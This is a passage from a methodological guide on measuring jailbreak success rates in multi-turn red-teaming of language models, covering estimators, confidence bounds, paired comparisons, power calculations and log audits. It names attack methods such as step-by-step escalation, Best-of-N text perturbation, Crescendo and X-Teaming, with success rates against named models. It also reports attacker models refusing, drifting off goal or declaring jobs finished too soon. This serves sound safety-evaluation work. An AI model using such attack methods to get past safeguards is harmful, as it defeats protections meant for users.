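In the three-judge test by Zhang and colleagues, FITD, an attack that escalates in small steps, had up to 50 exchanges per goal against GPT-5. It reached 71.1% of goals by its own judge's verdicts, but only 12.0% when all three judges had to agree. Requiring agreement also rejects some real successes, so the difference doesn't measure how many were false, but a tester who sees such a large drop should read the replies. This is manageable for success within k, because a single reply is enough to count a goal as reached, so a 50-goal test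 has at most 50 replies to read.

### Attackers that remember, and searches that stop

The estimators assume that an attacker starts every conversation afresh. Suppose instead that the library attacker keeps notes, and its fourth conversation succeeds because the first three showed that questions about birds get the longest answers. Without those three, the fourth would probably have failed. But the estimator for k = 2 averages over pairs such as the third and fourth, as if the attacker could have held those two without the others.

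The solution is to treat the whole search as one attempt. The tester lets the attacker use its full budget, records whether it reached the goal, then clears its memory and starts again. In the estimators, m and k then count searches instead of conversations. *Reject, Remember, Retry* does this with an attacker that keeps a record of rejected messages. Each search may send the target at most 20 messages, and success within five is measured over five independent searches. On HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, the version with the larger attacker model had a success rate of 24.4% in one search and 42.2% within five. If all the goals had been equally hard, the rate within five would have been 75%, so differences between goals matter for whole searches too.

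Stopping at the first success causes a milder problem. If the conversations are otherwise independent, the share of goals reached by conversation k is still a valid estimate of success within k, up to the limit on conversations. However, the share of each goal's conversations that succeed overstates the per-conversation rate on average. For goals with a success probability of 0.2 and a limit of ten conversations, that share averages 39%, nearly twice the true rate, because testing stops early on lucky goals and leaves them with a high share of successes. With only such data, a tester can estimate the per-conversation rate from the first conversation on each goal, but can't estimate success in all k conversations, since no goal has more than one recorded success.

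### When nothing succeeds

An attacker may fail in every conversation with a very robust target. If the attacker's true probability of success on a goal is p per conversation, the chance of 50 failures in 50 conversations is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls below 5% only when p exceeds 5.8%, so 50 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of conversations.

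| Conversations, all failures | Highest rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an attack succeeds in 3% of conversations, 50 conversations would produce at least one success 78% of the time. About one tester in five would see none and might call the target safe, even though the next person to try 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting through.

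In the tests for *SEMA-Auto*, for example, X-Teaming had no successes against Claude Haiku 4.5 on 159 goals, which is compatible with an average success rate of up to 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues recorded one success in 159 with a different configuration. The two results are consistent, although only the first supports the headline "never jailbroken".

How the conversations were spread over goals determines what the limit applies to. Suppose 20 conversations on each of 50 goals all fail. The average success rate over those goals is then at most about 0.3%, but any one goal could still have a rate of 14%, because it was tested in only 20 conversations. For the wider population of goals, the limit is about 6%, the same as for one conversation per goal. If attacks always succeeded on 5.8% of the goals in that population, a random selection of 50 would miss all of them 5% of the time, and repeating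 the selected goals would never reveal them.

### Extrapolating to more attempts

Testing 1,000 attempts on every goal is often too expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that predicts success within a large number of attempts, N, from a smaller number, n. It assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over this curve gives, for large N,

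success within N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of goals still unbroken therefore shrinks as a power of N, and α sets the speed. A small α means that many goals have success probabilities very close to zero, and these take a long time to break. (One passage of the paper has this backwards and associates a small α with rapidly growing risk.)

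To use the method, a tester makes n attempts on each goal, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version then starts from the observed success within n, written Sₙ:

success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n/N)^α

If an attacker has achieved 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of goals not yet achieved, so the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 80%.

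Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench goals with three attackers, two targets and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per goal in each of the 12 combinations, which let them measure the true success rate within N = 1,000 attempts, and then predicted that rate from random samples of 100 attempts. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points for the shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)ᴺ, where c is the number of successes in n sampled attempts. The shortcut's error is larger mainly because it predicts a zero chance of success for any goal with no successes in the 100 sampled attempts. In the two combinations reported, ten attempts per goal were enough to predict the success rate for N = 50 to within two points.

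The same experiments show why ranking attacks by their one-shot success rates can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own judge, the fitted curves put the one-shot rate at about 15% for Best-of-N, which makes random text changes, and about 27% for ADV-LLM, a model trained to write endings for harmful requests. Best-of-N overtook ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt, and within 1,000 attempts it reached 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

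These results are impressive for such a simple model, but they depend on the shape of its beta curve near zero, where small samples contain the least information. A goal with a success probability of 0.001 will show no success in 100 attempts 90% of the time, and will then look the same as an unbreakable goal. Over 1,000 attempts, it will be reached at least once 63% of the time. Because small samples can't reliably distinguish these goals, the predictions rely on the assumed curve. The curve passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, and the largest error, 6.1 points, came in one of the other three. The predictions were also too low in nine of the 12 combinations, which understates the risk.

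None of the three attackers holds a conversation. For multi-turn attackers, there are several reasons to expect larger errors:

- **Memory.** The formula requires independent attempts with a constant success probability. An attacker that learns from its failures could do better than predicted, and one that works through its best ideas first could do worse. Predictions about whole searches avoid this problem, but a tester can rarely afford 100 searches per goal.
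- **Goals that never succeed.** A beta curve has no goals at exactly zero, so the prediction always approaches 100%. In the example where a quarter of goals never succeed, a beta curve with the same average and spread predicts more than 99% within 1,000 conversations. The true figure is 75%. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula with a separate share of unbreakable goals, but estimating that share runs into the same lack of information near zero.
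- **Judge errors.** If the judge sometimes passes a refusal, every goal appears breakable in the end, and the method will extrapolate the judge's mistakes along with the attacker's successes.

The confidence interval for this version doesn't account for any of these problems. It allows for uncertainty in α but treats the observed success within n conversations as exact. A tester can at least check the method on the attacker being tested by fitting it to the first five conversations on each goal, predicting success within 20, and then running the other 15 to compare. If that prediction is off, it isn't worth using the method to predict success within 1,000 conversations.

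### Fifteen runs of a multi-turn attacker

*MT-JailBench* has the closest multi-turn data. Zhang and colleagues made 15 successive runs with Crescendo's method of writing messages and 15 with X-Teaming's, keeping the rest of the attacker the same. After each run, they dropped the goals the attacker had already achieved. Crescendo, which used one fixed strategy, reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming, which used a new strategy in every run, improved more gradually. They ended with similar success rates, so a comparison after one run would have exaggerated the difference between them. Some goals were still not achieved after all 15 runs.

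The number of new successes in such a test can decline even if the attacker isn't running out of ideas. In the example with three kinds of goals, an attacker that never changes would succeed on 40% of the goals in the first run, 27% of the remaining ones in the second and 18% in the third, because it achieves the easy goals first. The goals that remain may still be achievable, since fifteen failures on a goal are consistent with a success probability of up to 18%.

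Dropping broken goals makes sense if the tester only wants to measure success within k. With 50 goals in the example's proportions, it would reduce 15 runs from 750 conversations to about 270. But a goal that the judge wrongly marks as broken is never tested again, and the later runs can't improve the estimate of the per-conversation rate because they repeat only the failed goals. For X-Teaming, the curve also depends on the order of the strategies. The same 15 strategies in another order would break the same goals in the end, apart from chance, but could make the attacker look much faster or slower.

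## Telling a real difference from run-to-run variation

Testers usually measure a success rate in order to compare it with another one. Three decisions come up most often.

| Decision | Quantity compared | Design | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is target B more robust than target A? | Average over goals of A's success probability minus B's | Same attacker, judge and goals, with the two targets mixed in time | Paired test on the goals' differences |
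| Did a defence help? | The same average, for one target without and with the defence | Fresh attacks on both versions, mixed in time | Paired test, or a test on whole runs |
| Does a rerun contradict an earlier result? | Later rate minus earlier rate | Same configuration and goals | Difference against the uncertainty of both results |

A statistical test cannot make two rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

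### Pairing by goal

Suppose a tester runs an attacker against two targets, with five conversations per goal on the same 50 goals, and the attacker succeeds in 50% of conversations with target A and 40% with target B. For each goal, the tester subtracts B's success rate from A's. The 50 differences average 10 percentage points, and the standard error of that average is their standard deviation divided by √50. If the standard deviation is 32 points, the standard error is 4.5 points and the 95% interval runs from 1 to 19 points.

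Combining the two rates' separate standard errors would give a standard error of 6.8 points for the difference and an interval from −3 to 23. Pairing narrows the interval because a goal that is hard with one target is usually hard with the other, and subtracting the results goal by goal removes that shared difficulty.

A tester who prefers resampling should again draw whole goals, this time keeping each goal's conversations with both targets together. Drawing conversations one by one would also break the pairs, and in this example, with 20 conversations per goal, it would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 3.3.

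These intervals apply to all goals of that kind. If the claim covers only the 50 goals tested, the variance of the difference is just the sum of the two targets' rerun variances. With a within-goal variance of 0.16 for each target, the standard error falls to 3.6 points.

With one conversation per goal, the usual choice is *McNemar's test*, which ignores the goals where both targets had the same outcome. Suppose the attacker succeeded against only target A on 13 goals and against only target B on 8. If the targets were equally robust, each of those 21 successes would be equally likely to be against A or B. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 8 would then happen 38% of the time, so this result is no evidence of a difference.

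*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that pairing and repetition together make much smaller differences between models detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test on single answers. Either comparing the models question by question (pairing) or averaging over repeated answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. After pairing, most of the remaining noise usually came from variation in the models' answers. Repeats therefore help more when comparing models than when estimating a single rate, at least on ordinary benchmarks.

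### Why overlapping intervals don't show equality

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 200 of 400 independent conversations with target A and 168 of 400 with target B. The 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap, at 45% to 55% and 37% to 47%. But the 95% interval for the 8-point difference between them is 1 to 15 points, which excludes zero (p = 0.02).

Confidence intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals don't show whether the rates differ. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the rates differ by 3.9 standard errors of a single rate. For independent samples, a difference of 2.8 standard errors is enough for significance, and pairing lowers that threshold further.

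*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) is appropriately cautious in comparing two jailbreak monitors. It adds them to an existing guardrail and reports gains of 7.4 points (3.3 to 11.8) and 10.0 points (4.1 to 16.1). The paper doesn't claim that either monitor is better, because it has no interval for the paired difference.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size. To detect a difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level, each target needs about

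n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

conversations, where V is the sum of the two targets' variances for a single conversation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

For rates of 40% and 50% on independently drawn goals, V is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 conversations per target. If both targets face the same fixed goals and each has a within-goal variance of 0.16, V is 0.32 and about 250 conversations per target are enough, or five on each of 50 goals.

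To apply the result to other goals, the tester also has to allow for D, the variance from goal to goal in the difference between the two success probabilities. Miller gives the number of goals needed with m conversations per goal and target:

n = 7.85 × (D + W_A/m + W_B/m) / δ²

where W_A and W_B are the within-goal variances. Suppose the difference averages 10 points but has a standard deviation of 20 points across goals, so that D is 0.04.

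| What the result covers | Goals × conversations each | Conversations per target |
|---|---|---|
| All goals of that kind, separate goals for each target | 385 × 1 | 385 |
| Only these 50 goals | 50 × 5 | 250 |
| All goals of that kind, shared goals | 50 × 14 | 700 |
| All goals of that kind, shared goals | 100 × 4 | 400 |
| All goals of that kind, shared goals | 283 × 1 | 283 |

Now suppose the tester runs the attacker only once over the 50 goals against each target. Even for a claim about those goals alone, the difference has a standard error of 8 points. The test detects the true 10-point difference only 24% of the time, and 11% of the time the more robust target looks worse. An observed difference must be at least 16 points to be significant, so the significant results average about 20 points, twice the true difference. If researchers publish small tests only when the difference is significant,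 the literature will therefore exaggerate the differences.

Miller recommends about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference, but the example behind this figure contains a small arithmetic error. It gives D as 1/9, while its own assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the requirement from 969 questions to 727. The example also assumes no within-question variance, which is unrealistic for an attacker. With the within-goal variance of 1/6 that Miller uses elsewhere, and one conversation per goal, the requirement would be about 3,600 goals.

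Power calculators can also give the wrong sample size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a shortcut that adjusts an unpaired formula for pairing but counts the variance of only one model, so it gives about half the required sample size. For independent samples with rates of 40% and 50%, a calculator should return about 385 per target. If it returns about 190, it has left out one target's variance.

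### Published run counts

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives how many complete runs of each agent are needed when comparing two coding agents with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The three standard deviations are the lowest, median and highest run-to-run values in its experiments.

| Difference to detect | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
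| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each run covers 500 programming tasks, so 36 runs mean 18,000 attempts per agent. The bottom row doesn't apply to a small attack test, because a run over the 50 goals above has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. With that value, the same formula, 2 × 7.85 × (SD/δ)², gives five runs for a 10-point difference. The table also covers only reruns on the same tasks.

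In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each combination of agent and model 52 times on a single coding task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. From the differences they observed, they estimate that detecting the benefit of a larger model takes about 21 runs of each model, and that telling two agents apart takes 39 runs of each on one model and 113 on another. When they compared two agents on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

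These are again coding results, and they use a continuous quality score instead of success or failure. A run here is one attempt at one task, so 113 runs correspond to 113 conversations on one goal, not 113 passes over a goal set. The estimates for telling agents apart use the widest gaps in the data, which the researchers acknowledge makes the task look easier than it is. The study still gives good reason not to rank attackers on three attempts.

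### Did the defence help?

Paired tests suit the evaluation of a defence because the same attack goals can be run with and without it. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which builds protective programs around AI agents, uses McNemar's test on 1,050 attack tasks. The attack succeeded only without the defence on 385 tasks and only with it on 11, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. The 11 don't show that the defence created new weaknesses, since rerunning the tasks with nothing changed would also turn some failures into successes.

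The test should be two-sided, because a defence can make things worse. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) reports that marking off untrusted text with delimiters lowered the success rate on one agent and raised it on another.

Their study also shows that repeatable results can be misleading. They used Agent Security Bench, which has 400 cases with attack instructions written in advance, so no attacker agent is involved. A prompt-based defence on Llama 3.1 8B lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points in one comparison and 1.8 in another. The two comparisons differed only in the Python interpreter's hash seed, which happened to determine whether the agent saw the attacker's tool first or last in a list. Repeating a run with the same seed gave the same 400 outcomes, so a tester who kept the seed fixed would have seen no variation.

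A detail like this shifts many cases at once, so the tester should vary it from run to run in both arms and treat each run as one observation. A *randomization test* then shuffles the labels "defended" and "undefended" among the runs and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per arm, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. With four runs per arm, it can reach 0.03.

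Bounite and Iklassov planted an artificial 3-point effect in their data to compare two significance tests. McNemar's test on single runs detected it 29.5% of the time. A randomization test with six tool orders per arm detected it in all 2,000 simulated comparisons.

A real fall in the attack success rate may not be an improvement, because the agent may simply have stopped working. In the decreases that Bounite and Iklassov attribute to a defence, 35% to 69% of the stopped attacks ended without the agent using any tool. The benchmark counts these as failed attacks, so a comparison of defences also needs a set of ordinary tasks to check that the agent still works.

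### When a test finds no difference

Suppose a developer runs the 50 goals once with a defence and once without, and the attack success rate is 40% both times. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +16 points, so the defence might have prevented more than a third of the successes, or added as many. The developer therefore can't conclude that the defence has no effect.

To show that two rates agree, the developer has to choose a *margin* in advance, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. The standard method, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), asks whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall as large as the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. If the true difference is zero, 80% power takes about

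n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × V / margin²

conversations per target. On fixed goals with V = 0.32, that is 274 for a margin of 10 points and about 1,100 for 5 points. With 50 conversations the 90% interval extends 13 points either way, so the test can't show agreement within 10 points even when the two rates are identical.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the claims had a numerical margin set in advance. Singh's tables of the number of test questions needed use 0.84 where the formula above has 1.28. If the true difference is zero, this gives about 60% power, not the stated 80%, so the question counts should be about 38% higher.

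The margin should depend on the decision at hand. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses 2 points, as the smallest difference that might affect whether to deploy a model. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses 10 points, to match the width of its difficulty bands. Both papers found statistically significant differences that fell within their margins, which can happen because a large test can detect a difference too small to matter.

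If researchers choose an equivalence margin after seeing the data, they can always pick one wide enough for the test to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from its data, but describes them only as bounds on the effects it can exclude and doesn't claim equivalence.

### Does a rerun contradict an earlier result?

An earlier run on the 50 goals gave 40%, and a rerun gave 54%. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 8.0 points, so the 14-point gap has a p-value of 0.08. Any rerun result from 24% to 56% would have been compatible with the first run.

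The common shortcut of checking whether the new rate falls inside the old 95% interval will wrongly flag about one faithful rerun in six as different, even if that interval correctly describes run-to-run variation. This happens because the interval allows for the variation in only one of the two runs.

If the earlier report gives results for each goal, the tester can pair them with the new ones. If it gives only a rate and a standard error, the tester can use Miller's unpaired formula, which divides the difference between the two rates by √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This works even when the two tests used different random selections of goals. When they used the same goals, the formula is conservative, because the standard errors also include variation between goals that the two runs share.

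A nonsignificant rerun doesn't necessarily refute a reported difference. Suppose a paper reports that a defence lowered the success rate by 16 points with a standard error of 8, just enough for significance. Even if the true effect is exactly 16 points, a rerun of the same size will be significant only about half the time. If the rerun finds a nonsignificant 6 points, the two estimates differ by 10 points with a standard error of about 11, which is consistent with chance. A rerun needs to be considerably larger than the original to settle whether the defence works.

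### Many comparisons at once

Comparing every pair among seven targets takes 21 tests. If all seven were equally robust, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce one false difference on average, and at least one about 44% of the time. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) makes these 21 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing and finds 14 significant differences. That is far more than chance would produce, so some of the models surely differ, but any single pair with a p-value just under 0.05 remains doubtful.

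*Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false difference to 5%. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21 (0.0024), the next smallest with 0.05/20 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. To detect a 10-point difference at the 0.0024 threshold with 80% power, the tester needs about 480 conversations per target on the fixed goals instead of 250.

Naming one main comparison before the test and treating the rest as exploratory takes fewer runs than correcting for every comparison. A tester who does correct should count every attacker, harm category and judge that they would have reported if it had shown a difference. In a full ranking, close neighbours may be impossible to separate at any practical sample size. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small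 for the test to detect with 80% power.

### Mixing the targets in time

If a tester attacks target A on Monday and target B on Saturday, any change in the service between the two days becomes part of the measured difference between the targets. Running more conversations on the same two days would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, found daily and weekly cycles in the performance of a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o. They sent it the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. These cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the series, and the gap between the best and worst points of the combined cycle was 14% of the full score. Each separate cycle moved the score by only about 1.5 points either way, so most pairs of test times would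 differ by much less than the full gap. The researchers suspect server load but didn't test that explanation. In a smaller five-day check, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found GPT-4.1's average results fairly stable.

Mixing the targets takes almost no extra work. For each goal, the tester can start a conversation with each target at about the same time, in random order. The judge should also score the transcripts in mixed order, so that a change in the judge doesn't affect only one target.

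Once the data are collected, pairing runs by goal can't correct for batches having been run at different times. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own comparisons, some of which used batches at least a day apart, and says that a new test within one period, with the order reversed, would have settled the matter. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also ran their two models a day apart, but they had some support from an earlier, smaller batch in which the runs overlapped in time and the larger model had a similar advantage.

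### Why a shared seed doesn't pair hosted models

When the tester controls the sampling, using the same seed for both targets can be another way to pair conversations. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same random numbers at each step, so that similar models tended to choose the same token. This cut the number of samples needed by up to 75% for very similar models, such as compressed versions of one original, but saved nothing for very different models, whose scores were almost uncorrelated. The method also requires both models to use the same set of tokens.

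Two hosted models rarely meet these conditions. The provider may not offer a seed, and even if it does, the tester can't make two services use the same random numbers in the same way. Conversation 3 with target A therefore has no special connection to conversation 3 with target B, even if both use seed 3. The tester should average each target's conversations on each goal and pair only those averages.

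## Checking for failed calls, attacker refusals and wrong settings

The calculations so far assume that the target resisted an actual attack in every conversation recorded as a failure. But a failure can also be recorded because the attacker's service returned an error or the attacker refused to write the next message. Both look like robustness in a results table. If their frequency varies between runs, they also look like random variation, and doing more runs won't remove them.

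### Overload errors counted as refusals

The best-documented case is *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Galip Erdem, May 2026). It tests agents that attack computer systems, not conversational jailbreaks, but the same faults could affect any attacker agent. Four models each made 100 attempts to break into a deliberately vulnerable test system with three weak services, and full success meant breaking into all three.

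| Attacker model | Full success | What happened in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 8 gave up early, 7 reached the step limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 39 cut short by service errors |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 23 reached the step limit, 21 declared the job finished too soon |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25% | 52 declared the job finished too soon, 20 gave up early, 3 reached the step limit |

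An early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude because the program running the attacker counted server errors as refusals. Of the 1,135 calls to Claude, 91 returned errors because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The program retried calls that hit a rate limit, but it labelled every other failed call to Anthropic a refusal. In the first two steps of a run, it responded to a "refusal" by reminding the model that the test was authorized. From the third step on, it ended the run. The errors affected 42 runs and ended 39 of them early.

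Erdem found the mistake by going through the logs. All 91 "refusals" contained the same error message and came back in about half a second, whereas Claude's real replies took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude cooperated for four steps and then "refused" the fifth under the same instructions. Other developers had reported the same error during the same hours. On one of the three services, Claude's success rate fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. A tester who looked only at the success rates could easily have attributed the drop to a new safeguard.

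The audit also found that Claude had run at the wrong temperature. Erdem meant to run all four models at 0.3, but the program never sent a temperature to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. Its run-to-run variation therefore can't be compared with that of the other models.

The program also trimmed the conversation history for the three hosted models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini), keeping only the opening and the last ten messages. The locally run Qwen model kept its full history. In 57% of runs, Qwen reused login details it had found earlier, while Claude and Gemini never did. Trimming may have contributed to this difference by removing login details from the history, but it can't fully explain it, because GPT-4o-mini reused login details in 49% of runs with the same trimming.

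Claude's 61% success rate counts 39 runs interrupted by errors as failures, so it is a lower limit on what Claude would have achieved without the interruptions. Excluding those runs leaves 61 successes in 61 runs and moves Claude from second place to first. The corrected paper still treats 61% as an unbiased success rate, on the grounds that the errors were unrelated to the model's behaviour.

That recount isn't quite fair either, because it drops the runs that hit errors and failed but keeps the three that hit errors and succeeded. A consistent rule would drop all 42 runs that hit errors, leaving 58 successes in 58 runs. Both rules give a 100% success rate here, but the inconsistent one would have inflated the rate for a less successful attacker.

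### Attackers that refuse or drift

Attackers sometimes refuse because many are built on models with safety training. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA*, a framework for multi-turn attacks, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026). The refusal rate depends on the model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains one model to play both attacker and target. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused 25% of the time, while Qwen attackers did not refuse.

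Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) found in *ATTCK-R* that most of the instruction-tuned models they tried refused the attacker's role, either by producing malformed output or by writing well-formed messages with no attack in them. The second kind of refusal is hard to spot because the target answers a harmless message and the judge correctly finds no harm.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a severe case of refusal among 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting security tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. Nearly all the model's messages in them were apologies for not complying, which it kept submitting as answers. Its low score on those tasks therefore didn't measure whether it could solve them. Other models made an attempt and then stopped,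 saying the task was impossible or asking the user for help.

Owiredu-Ashley trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama attacker on examples of attacks to avoid refusals. It pursued five goals against each of three targets, with one conversation of at most ten turns per goal. Four of the 15 conversations succeeded. The attacker still refused on three turns, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program sent Gemini nothing on those turns but counted them towards the ten-turn limit.

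The paper reports that Gemini's conversations lost three of ten possible turns this way, but its results imply 41 turns over the five conversations, so the loss was about 7%. The lost turns probably had little effect on the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which gave way in two conversations, while Gemini gave way in one.

More importantly, all three attacker refusals occurred against the same target, Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that Gemini's own refusals may have triggered the attacker's remaining safety training. If so, a target can get a better robustness score by making this particular attacker refuse, which would not protect it against an attacker that doesn't refuse.

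Attackers can also stop pursuing their goal during long conversations. In earlier trials with up to 30 turns, the ADVERSA attacker began to abandon its goal after about 15 turns and to copy the target's helpful tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this *attacker drift* and attributes it to the training data, which contained only single-turn attacks. As a conversation grows, the target's polite prose makes up more of the text the attacker reads. Cutting the limit to ten turns and telling the attacker not to mirror the target reduced the problem. A tester who simply compared 15 turns with 30 might have concluded that the target withstands long pressure, even though the attacker had stopped applying pressure for much of that time.

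Owiredu-Ashley warns that a test using one off-the-shelf attacker, without measuring the attacker's failures, has "unconstrained error bars on the attacker side". That applies to ADVERSA too, as the paper acknowledges, because one conversation per goal and target can't show how much the attacker varies. Repeating the conversations would measure that variation but wouldn't correct for an attacker that refuses more often against one target than another, so the tester also has to record refusals and drift.

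### Time limits, unreadable verdicts and ignored settings

A time limit can make a target look more robust than it is if the attacker's provider is busy, because the program spends much of the allowed time waiting and the attacker gets fewer turns. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework, has a separate limit on working time, which excludes time spent waiting to retry rate-limited calls, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. Limiting the number of turns instead of the time also avoids the problem.

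A judge's verdict can arrive cut off or in the wrong format. This happened to two of about 336 verdicts in ADVERSA, and the program recovered both scores. When a score can't be recovered, the result depends on the software's rules. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect leaves out an attempt if it can't read the judge's verdict, but marks the attempt wrong if the tested model's own answer is in the wrong format. In the documentation's example, one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error and one unreadable verdict give a score of 1/2. If the error had happened during the attempt and the tester had chosen to score unfinished attempts, the score could be 1/3.

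Averaging over repeats can hide a missing verdict. If a goal has two conversations, and one succeeds while the other has an unreadable verdict, Inspect's default average for that goal is 100%, and the summary lists no unscored goals. Only the records of the individual conversations show the missing verdict.

A refusal is a result if it comes from the target, but a fault in the test if it comes from the attacker. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* says that, by default, Inspect doesn't treat a model's refusal as an error and scores whatever the agent produced. This suits refusals by the target, but it can also record an attacker's refusal as a failed attack without reporting an error.

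The usage records need checking as well as the settings in the configuration file. In its transcript review, UK AISI set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but only the usage records showed that two models from one developer barely used any reasoning tokens.

### Count, drop or retry

Suppose a tester runs one conversation for each of 100 goals. The attacker succeeds in 40, the target resists in 40, and the attacker refuses to attack in the other 20.

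| Rule for the 20 attacker failures | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed attacks | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Drop them | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| Retry them | 40 plus the successes among the 20 repeats, of 100 | 40% to 60% |

Retrying gives 50% if the repeats succeed as often as the other 80 conversations did, but they may not, because attackers probably refuse more on some goals than on others. Suppose half the goals are mild, and the attacker never refuses on them and succeeds on 35 of 50. On the 50 more harmful goals, it refuses 20 times and succeeds in 5 of the other 30 conversations. If the repeats succeed at that same rate of one in six, they add about three successes, and the overall rate is 43%. Dropping the refusals gave 50% because it removed 20 of the hardest goals from the test. If the attacker refuses those 20 goals every time, the rate stays at 40% after retrying.

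Attacker failures should be counted as failed attacks when the claim is about the attacker, or about how often this exact configuration succeeds. Qwen's 52 premature endings in Erdem's study should count against its success rate, because a security team using that model would have the same problem. Runs that reach the step limit should count too, since the limit is part of the configuration. But this is a poor way to compare targets. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two targets when the attacker doesn't refuse, but it refuses in 20 of 100 runs against one of them. The measured success rate will be 40% against that target and 50% against the other.

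Dropping conversations that hit an error is defensible when the fault has nothing to do with the goal, the target or how the conversation was going. An outage that prevents some conversations from starting nearly meets this condition. Errors partway through don't, because longer conversations make more calls and so are more likely to hit one. Suppose successful attacks take 4 calls, failed ones take 20, and the true success rate is 40%. If each call has a 5% chance of an unrecoverable error, dropping every conversation with an error raises the expected success rate to 60%.

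Retrying is usually best for service errors, provided that the program repeats only the failed call and not the whole conversation. An overloaded server has produced no reply, so resending the request loses nothing and keeps the conversation history intact. Retrying after a time-out is less clearly right, because it will favour short replies if long ones time out more often.

Repeating whole conversations is riskier. UK AISI warns that if certain inputs tend to trigger an error, a retry rule gives those inputs extra chances of success. It advises checking whether retried attempts have different results from the rest. Retrying after an attacker refuses is reasonable if the tester treats retries as part of the attacker, sets the same retry limit for every target, and counts any remaining refusals as failures. The decision to retry must never depend on whether the attack was succeeding.

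### Auditing the logs before computing a rate

The procedure below adapts *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) to attacker agents. Researchers from UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluator METR and other organizations wrote the guide.

1. Before the first counted run, list the possible faults and choose a rule for each: count, drop or retry. Keep separate labels for a refusal by the target, a refusal by the attacker, a service error, a time-out and an unreadable verdict.

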